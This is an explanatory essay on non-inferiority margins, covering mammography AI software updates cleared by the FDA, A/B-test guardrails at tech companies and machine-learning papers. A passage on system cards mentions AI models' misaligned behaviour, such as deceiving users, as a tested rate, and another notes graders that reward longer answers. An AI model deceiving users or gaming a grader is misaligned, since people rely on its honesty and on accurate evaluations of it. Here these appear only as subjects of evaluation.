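DeepHealth, the maker of Saige-Dx, tested its updated model on 2,002 mammograms, 259 of them showing cancer, from 12 US sites. According to the summary, which the consultancy Innolitics reproduces, the primary endpoint was non-inferiority to the previous version, and the update "met the pre-specified performance criteria". DeepHealth does not give the performance measure, the margin, any accuracy figures or a confidence interval, so a hospital cannot tell whether the test ruled out a loss of 2 points or only a loss of 10.

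The size of the test set gives a rough idea of the margin it could support. If the endpoint was sensitivity and the versions disagreed on 7% of the cancers, 259 cancers would give 80% power for a margin of about 4.6 percentage points. The margin would be different for a test of AUC.

Some of the mammograms came from the test of an earlier version. DeepHealth says it did not use any of them for training or internal testing. Its developers may still have known how the earlier version performed on them, and the summary doesn't describe any adjustment for reusing them.

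DeepHealth also reports similar performance trends across age, race, breast density and lesion type. The test set included 116 Asian women. If cancer was as common among them as in the whole set, about 15 had it, which is far too few to test for non-inferiority in that group.

DeepHealth did not repeat its study of radiologists using the software, because it considered the earlier study still applicable. That study compared doctors with and without the software, and the new test compared two versions of the software. Abbott combined two sets of stent trials in a similar way, but it counted the uncertainty in both comparisons when it set its margin. DeepHealth's summary does not include such a calculation.

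#### MammoScreen 4: a superiority criterion under another name

Therapixel, a French company, said its test aimed to show non-inferiority to "the previous version of MammoScreen". But according to the summary reproduced by Innolitics, its acceptance criterion was that the lower limit of the 95% interval for the difference be positive, which makes it a superiority test, or a non-inferiority test with a margin of zero. Each of 1,475 patients had mammograms on two Hologic scanners, the older Dimension and the newer Envision.

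| AUC measured for | MammoScreen 4 on Envision | MammoScreen 2 on Dimension | Difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole examination | 0.894 | 0.867 | 0.027 (0.002 to 0.052) |
| Each breast | 0.919 | 0.895 | 0.023 (0.002 to 0.045) |
| Each finding | 0.891 | 0.837 | 0.055 (0.032 to 0.077) |

The update passed on all three measures, twice by only 0.002. Therapixel reports p < 0.0001 for each, which can't be right for a superiority test on the first two rows, where the intervals imply p-values of about 0.03. The reported values would fit a non-inferiority test with a margin of roughly 0.02, so the company may have run that test and then reported a stricter criterion that the results also met. This would not harm patients, since a model that passes for superiority also passes for non-inferiority with any margin.

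The choice of comparison is a bigger problem, because both the software and the scanner changed. If Envision produces clearer images, some or all of the gain may come from the scanner, and a slightly worse model could have passed. The test shows that the new combination ranks cases better than the old one, which is useful to a clinic buying both, but not that a clinic with the older scanner would benefit from the new software.

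The predicate was also MammoScreen 3, not MammoScreen 2. Therapixel concludes that version 4 is non-inferior to the predicate, but the summary contains no direct comparison of the two. Version 2 may have been the natural reference for patients without earlier mammograms, since the summary lists version 3's accuracy only for patients whose earlier mammograms were available.

#### The published margins in MammoScreen's plan

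Therapixel's submission also included a PCCP, and the summary gives its margins. The plan covers two changes, extending the software to GE scanners and to those of one other manufacturer. Non-inferiority here means the software works about as well on the new scanner's images as on Hologic's. The plan uses the same three kinds of AUC, and most comparisons require the lower limit of the difference to be −0.02 or higher.

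The table shows the figures for whole examinations. Three-dimensional mammograms come with two-dimensional images, which can be standard X-rays or synthetic images computed from the 3D scan.

| Reference version and images | AUC (95% interval) | Estimate minus its lower limit | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version 1, 2D only | 0.89 (0.87 to 0.91) | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Version 2, 3D with either kind of 2D image | 0.89 (0.87 to 0.91) | 0.02 | 0.02 |
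| Version 3, 3D with standard 2D, plus earlier mammograms | 0.93 (0.91 to 0.94) | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Version 3, 3D with synthetic 2D, plus earlier mammograms | 0.89 (0.84 to 0.93) | 0.05 | 0.05 |

The last two columns are identical, and the same is true of the margins for individual breasts and findings. Therapixel does not explain its choice, but the margin appears to be the sampling error of the reference version's test. The widest margin applies to the group for which the company had the least precise evidence, although patients in that group have no reason to accept a loss two and a half times as large.

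The 0.02 margin is still hard to meet. If the company tests a new scanner on as much data as it had for the old one, and counts the uncertainty in both results, the new scanner would fail even if the two observed AUCs were equal, because the lower confidence limit for the difference would be about −0.028. But like any margin on AUC, it does not limit how much sensitivity can fall at the cut-off in use.

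When the same patients have mammograms on both scanners, the plan uses fixed floors instead. For whole examinations on 2D images, for example, the lower limit of the AUC on the new scanner must be at least 0.84. Nearly all the floors are 0.05 below the reference version's estimate. Using fixed floors wastes the extra precision of paired data.

If the software does not prove non-inferior on GE images, the plan allows Therapixel to retrain it and try again under the second change. The summary doesn't specify whether the second attempt would use new test cases. Users will receive an email at least two weeks before an update and can decline it.

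#### Lunit INSIGHT MMG: a fixed target

Lunit, which also makes the tuberculosis software described earlier, updated the model in its mammography product and tested the new version on 2,412 mammograms from 28 US facilities. According to the clearance documents published by the FDA (2026), the goal was an AUC with a lower confidence limit above 0.903. The AUC was 0.9104, with a confidence interval from 0.896 to 0.925, and Lunit reports that it achieved the goal.

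By these figures it did not, because 0.896 is below 0.903. The interval implies a p-value of about 0.16 for a test against 0.903, but Lunit reports p < 0.05. One of the numbers may be a misprint, or 0.903 may have been the old version's AUC and the real criterion may have allowed a small loss from it. In that case, any margin above 0.007 would have been enough.

Even a clear pass would not show whether the new version is as good as the old one, because Lunit gives no results for the old version on these mammograms. As with the benchmarks for hip implants, how hard a fixed target is to meet depends on how difficult the cases are.

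An AUC target also would not detect a general rise in scores, like the one when Lunit updated its tuberculosis software. Lunit reports a sensitivity of 82.4% and a specificity of 81.5% at the default cut-off, but sets no target for either. A radiology department would need the old version's figures on the same cases to know whether to expect more false alarms.

### Planned changes outside the United States

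Other regulators are adopting similar plans. The International Medical Device Regulators Forum, a group of national authorities, set out shared principles in *Essential Principles and Content of Predetermined Change Control Plans* (2026), which states that acceptance criteria should be "quantitative, statistically sound, appropriate to the risk, and clinically meaningful". Therapixel's margins are quantitative, but its summary does not show that they are clinically meaningful.

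The principles are not binding and do not set margins. IMDRF notes that some countries may not accept such plans, so a company might be able to release an update in one country while it waits for permission in another.

The European Union's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires a new assessment when a high-risk system undergoes a "substantial modification". For systems that continue to learn after they go on sale, a change does not count as one if the provider determined it in advance and documented it for the first assessment. The Act leaves the provider and the assessors to decide how much loss of accuracy is acceptable.

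### Should margins be public?

The FDA's case-by-case approach is well justified because the acceptable loss of sensitivity depends on how common the disease is, what doctors do with the result and how well they would manage without the software. Software that moves urgent X-rays up a queue does less harm by missing a case than software that decides whether anybody looks at the image. The FDA points out that a change suitable for one device may be unsuitable for another.

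A single official margin could easily make matters worse. Many researchers already use 5 points because earlier studies did, and making 5 points official would remove what little pressure they have to justify it. Companies whose devices need a margin of 1 point would then have a strong argument for using 5.

These objections apply to a uniform margin, not to publishing the margin that the FDA accepted for each device. Hospitals have to decide whether to install an update, and a statement that it met undisclosed criteria gives them little basis for that decision. Publication also lets outsiders check a company's work, which they cannot do in the same way for Saige-Dx. They can see the link between Therapixel's margins and its sampling error, and the inconsistency in Lunit's figures, only because the companies published those numbers.

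The FDA allows companies to leave trade secrets out of public documents, and companies may argue that their acceptance criteria qualify. This argument is weak for most updates, because a margin shows how much performance loss a company would tolerate and almost nothing about how its model works. A more plausible reason for companies' reluctance to publish margins is that they don't want to advertise that the next version may be slightly worse.

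The more serious risk is that published margins will become precedents. If a company's test methods for an update differ from those in the rest of its submission, the FDA lets it justify them by citing other submissions that used the same methods for similar changes. Companies could search the public summaries for the widest margin the agency has accepted and ask for the same. Publishing the clinical reasons for each margin would make this harder, because a company would have to show that the reasons also apply to its own device.

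The FDA already recommends that public documents summarise the performance requirements that an update must meet under a PCCP. The public document for MammoScreen 4 does so in two short tables. The recommendation doesn't cover the reasons for choosing a margin, or updates that go through an ordinary 510(k), as Saige-Dx's did.

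## Margins in software releases and language models

Companies can change their websites and apps without a regulator's permission. They usually decide whether to release a change by running an A/B test, which gives a random share of users the new version and compares their behaviour with that of users who keep the old one. The test is like a randomised trial with users in place of patients, but the company sets the margin, runs the test and makes the decision itself.

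A software change that improves one metric can worsen another. Teams therefore choose success metrics, which the change should improve, and guardrail metrics, such as loading time, crashes or complaints, which it must not worsen by more than a set margin.

### Spotify's release rule

Schultzberg, Ankargren and Frånberg (2024), in *Risk-aware product decisions in A/B tests with multiple metrics*, set out the rule used at the music-streaming company Spotify. A team releases a change only if

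- at least one success metric is significantly better,
- every guardrail metric is significantly non-inferior,
- no metric is significantly worse, and
- no check on the experiment itself fails, such as the check that the two groups have the expected sizes.

In their example, a change is meant to increase the minutes of music that people play, and minutes of podcasts are a guardrail in case the extra music comes at the expense of podcasts. The tutorial *Non-inferiority testing* (2021) explains that the test is reversed for metrics where higher is worse, such as loading time or customer service tickets, so the upper limit of the increase must be below the margin.

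The first two conditions resemble the acceptability rule of Feng and colleagues, except that the team names in advance which metrics can count as the gain. The third is stricter than an ordinary non-inferiority test. In an example from Spotify's *Lesson 1*, purchases per visitor fall by 0.2%, with an interval from −0.7% to +0.3%. The change passes with a margin of 1%. If the interval had run from −0.8% to −0.2%, it would still have been within the margin, but Spotify would advise against the release because purchases had measurably fallen.

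In a very large experiment, almost any real loss is statistically significant, so the third condition decides the outcome and the margin hardly matters. The margin mainly stops teams from releasing changes after experiments too small to detect a loss. This rule suits a feature that a team can redesign, but it would block an update that saves a lot of money and causes a tiny, well-measured loss.

### Many guardrails at once

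A change must pass every guardrail, so each guardrail test can use the full 5% error level, for the same reason that tests of separate patient groups can. A team with 2 success metrics and 10 guardrails therefore divides the 5% by 2 instead of 12 (Schultzberg, 2026, *Nobody Puts Bonferroni in a Corner*).

He also argues that wrongly passing a guardrail does no harm if the success metric has truly improved, because releasing the change is then correct. That is too strong, because a guardrail should stop a feature that lengthens listening but causes far more crashes. His conclusion still holds, because a change that breaches a guardrail's margin passes that guardrail at most 5% of the time.

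Adding guardrails makes a good change more likely to fail. If each of 10 independent guardrails has 80% power, a harmless change passes all of them about 11% of the time (0.8¹⁰). Schultzberg and his co-authors therefore divide the permitted 20% chance of missing a good change among the tests. With 10 guardrails and one requirement for success, each test is allowed a 1.8% chance (20% / 11), so it needs about 98% power. That takes roughly 2.3 times as many users as 80% power.

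### How companies choose the margins

Spotify's *What is a Non-inferiority Margin?* describes choosing the margin as a product decision that statistics alone can't settle. It advises teams to consider how important the guardrail is compared with the success metric and to express the margin in units meaningful to users, such as 50 milliseconds of app startup time. It also advises making the margin large enough to test with the users they have. EMA rejects such feasibility concerns as a reason for a margin in drug trials, but Spotify's teams can easily abandon or redesign a feature.

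Spotify sets margins for a whole product area so that teams cannot pick them after seeing their results. In 2025, 58 teams ran 520 experiments on the Spotify mobile home screen alone, so small losses can add up. Suppose 50 changes a year each slow the app's start by 5 milliseconds. Each slowdown is well within the margin, and an experiment would need a standard error of about 2 milliseconds to detect it reliably, but together they delay the start by a quarter of a second.

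Spotify advises teams new to guardrails to begin without a margin and only check whether a metric gets significantly worse. It acknowledges that this "no detected harm" rule can never show that a change is safe. But it says teams that have never tracked a metric tend to choose margins that either let everything through or block harmless changes.

Airbnb's system, as InfoQ's *Airbnb* (2021) describes it, sent a change to human reviewers if the estimated loss exceeded a threshold t. The standard error also had to be below a fraction of t, such as 0.8. A change with a true loss of t would pass the first check half the time. A non-inferiority test with a margin of t would pass it 5% of the time, but with a standard error of 0.8t, the test would require an estimated gain of about 0.3t over the old version. For sensitive metrics such as revenue, any significant loss also triggered a review. The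 system flagged about 25 experiments a month, and reviewers stopped about five of them.

*AgentX* (2026) describes AI agents that improve recommendation software. Here too, people review moderate losses, and the system automatically blocks only severe ones. It combines several business metrics into one score, much as net benefit combines two kinds of error.

### Releases that should change nothing

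Many updates, such as moving code to a new system or cutting computing costs, are meant to leave users' experience unchanged. *Neutral Is Not Free* (Alcain, Kang and colleagues, 2026), a study from Meta, reports that most experimentation platforms accept such a change if the confidence interval for its effect contains zero. This rule is easiest to pass with little data. Teams often give up on non-inferiority tests because the margins are so small that the tests need too many users.

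Their alternative is the expected loss, which multiplies the probability that the change is harmful by the average size of the harm if it is. For an estimated change m with standard error s, it equals

s × φ(m/s) − m × Φ(−m/s)

where φ and Φ are the density and cumulative probability of the standard normal distribution. If the estimate is exactly zero, the expected loss is 0.4 × s. With a standard error of 0.5% it is 0.2%, and with a standard error of 3% it is 1.2%. The rule blocks a change above 1% and sends it to reviewers from 0.3%, so it would block the noisier experiment, although both intervals contain zero.

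The table compares the rules at a standard error of about 1.05%, which the paper's thresholds imply for a typical experiment in its data.

| Rule | Estimate needed | Neutral change gets through | Change that is 1% worse gets through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interval contains zero | −2.06% | 97.5% | 84% |
| Expected loss up to 1% (not blocked) | −0.88% | 80% | 46% |
| Expected loss below 0.3% (no review) | +0.26% | 40% | 11% |
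| Non-inferiority with a 1% margin | +0.73% | 24% | 5% |

The non-inferiority test would need about seven times as many users to pass a neutral change 80% of the time. Expected loss is a reasonable compromise when a bad release is easy to reverse, but it gives much less protection than the test it replaces.

Alcain and colleagues chose the 1% threshold because it reproduced an expert committee's decisions on 17 past experiments, of which the committee launched 14 and blocked three. A threshold chosen this way reflects whatever tolerance the committee had. They also warn that teams may revise a change repeatedly until one version passes by luck, causing metrics to decline over time.

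### Two points, for three different reasons

Recent machine-learning papers that state a margin often choose 2 percentage points. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* compares typed decision models, which take a question and a list of options and return a probability for each option. A company might use one to route messages to departments. The researchers trained Laya, which anyone can download, on examples from new subject areas until its accuracy was non-inferior to that of Jev, which is available only through its vendor's online service. This took 250 to 8,000 labelled examples, except on LIAR2, a set of political statements to fact-check, where no number they tried was enough.

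They define a margin as the largest difference that does not matter in practice, but their 2-point margin reflects the precision of their data. They fixed it in advance for one comparison and kept it for all later comparisons of accuracy. At 95% accuracy, it allows the error rate to rise by 40%, from 5% to 7%. They advise users to set a smaller margin if a wrong action costs them much more than a human review.

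*DETECT-3B-Omni is Agnostic of Content and Demographics* tests whether a detector of AI-generated speech is equally accurate for different speakers and topics. It compares groups of recordings instead of two models, and the 99% interval for the difference has to lie within 2 points in both directions. The paper cites three clinical trials with wider margins: 8 points in the children's antibiotics trial, CAP-IT, 3.5 points in a trial measuring blood clots or death, and 12 points in a trial measuring control of HIV.

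These trials do not justify the margin. Their margins differ by a factor of more than three because the outcomes and treatments differ, and a longer list of trials could make almost any margin look strict. In CAP-IT, investigators would accept a loss of up to 8 points in return for giving children less antibiotic, but nobody benefits when a detector works worse for one group of speakers.

The detector's own error rate is a better basis for comparison. It was wrong on 1.7% of the 10,240 recordings, so a 2-point loss would more than double its errors. Accuracy was 98.7% for speakers from the eastern United States and 97.7% for those from the west, and the interval for the difference ran from 0.3 to 1.7 points. The researchers call the two groups equivalent, but the detector's error rate was about three-quarters higher for western speakers. The interval is probably too narrow, because it treats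 several recordings of the same speaker as independent.

*Stop Guessing When to Stop Testing* requires a new model to show a gain of 2 points. The paper simulates this rule on 100 pairs of leading models that interpret images and text. Results were checked after each batch of examples, using a stricter significance level to allow for the repeated checks. Testing stopped once the 2-point gain was established with 95% confidence or had become unlikely. On average, this took 63% of the examples that a fixed-size test would use. The paper notes that a gain of 0.1 points may not be worth deploying, which is a good reason to set some minimum but not to choose 2 points in particular.

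*Self-Verifier Capture in Unified Visual Generators* (2026) comes closer to the method used for drugs. It tests how rarely an image generator's training can use an outside check without losing quality. The margin is a share of the gain from using the check every time instead of never, which corresponds to M2 as a share of M1. Using the check one time in 64 is non-inferior only if the margin allows a loss of about 40% of that gain. The margin also can't be smaller than twice the standard error. This lower limit would favour noisy data, but it did not affect the results.

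### "Similar" in system cards

Companies that release large language models publish system cards, which report safety and capability tests. The cards and accompanying announcements often compare a model with earlier ones. When the AI company Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5, it described the model's level of misaligned behaviour, such as deceiving users, as low and "similar to that of Opus 4.8". Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reports "no new concerning alignment properties". The card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 states that the models "meet or exceed the cybersecurity performance" of Mythos 5 on Anthropic's internal tests.

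None of these three statements includes a margin or an interval, so none is a non-inferiority claim as worded. If misaligned behaviour is rare, a relative margin would suit it better than one in points, as it did for interval cancers in MASAI. For cybersecurity, a safety reviewer may also want to rule out a large increase in ability, since a model that is better at finding flaws is more useful to attackers.

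A comparison between model versions also fails if the test has changed. In September 2026, OpenAI corrected GPT-6 Astra's published scores on HealthBench, a test of answers to health questions, because it had misconfigured the earlier runs. It also updated some of its alignment tests. A company therefore has to rerun the reference model on the current version of a test instead of relying on the model's old scores.

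### Why language models are harder to compare

Many questions put to a chatbot have no single right answer, so a person or another language model grades the replies. Random grading errors shrink the measured difference between versions, as wrong labels do. Systematic errors are worse because they can favor one version. If the grader gives long answers higher scores and the update writes longer ones, the update's score can rise while its answers get worse.

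Language models also usually choose their words partly at random, so the same model can answer a question correctly one time and wrongly the next. Suppose a model answers one question in ten correctly only half the time and answers the rest consistently. Two runs of that model then disagree on about 5% of questions, and a test with a 2-point margin needs about 980 questions to give the model an 80% chance of passing against itself. Running each model five times per question and averaging the scores reduces the number needed to about 200. Balachandran's DISCERN could not pass such a model at a 1-point margin without labels, because the disagreement rate would never fall below 5%.

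Test tasks often come in clusters too. *Compute-Bounded Security Assurance* (2026) advises people comparing AI systems on software tasks to account for similarity among tasks from the same project, and warns that the usual resampling methods do not work when there are very few projects.

The most difficult problem is that test questions may not resemble what users ask. In the audit of typed decision models, the researchers used English requests to set a confidence level above which Jev's answers should be right 95% of the time. Answers above that level met the 95% target in only 8 of 51 other combinations of language and region, and ordinary typing mistakes also caused them to miss it. A candidate that is non-inferior on clean English questions could therefore be much worse for other users.

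An A/B test avoids this problem because it uses real requests, but it measures users' behavior, which is an imperfect guide to whether the answers were right. A user who believes a wrong answer has no reason to complain, so a guardrail on complaints would miss many of the most important errors.
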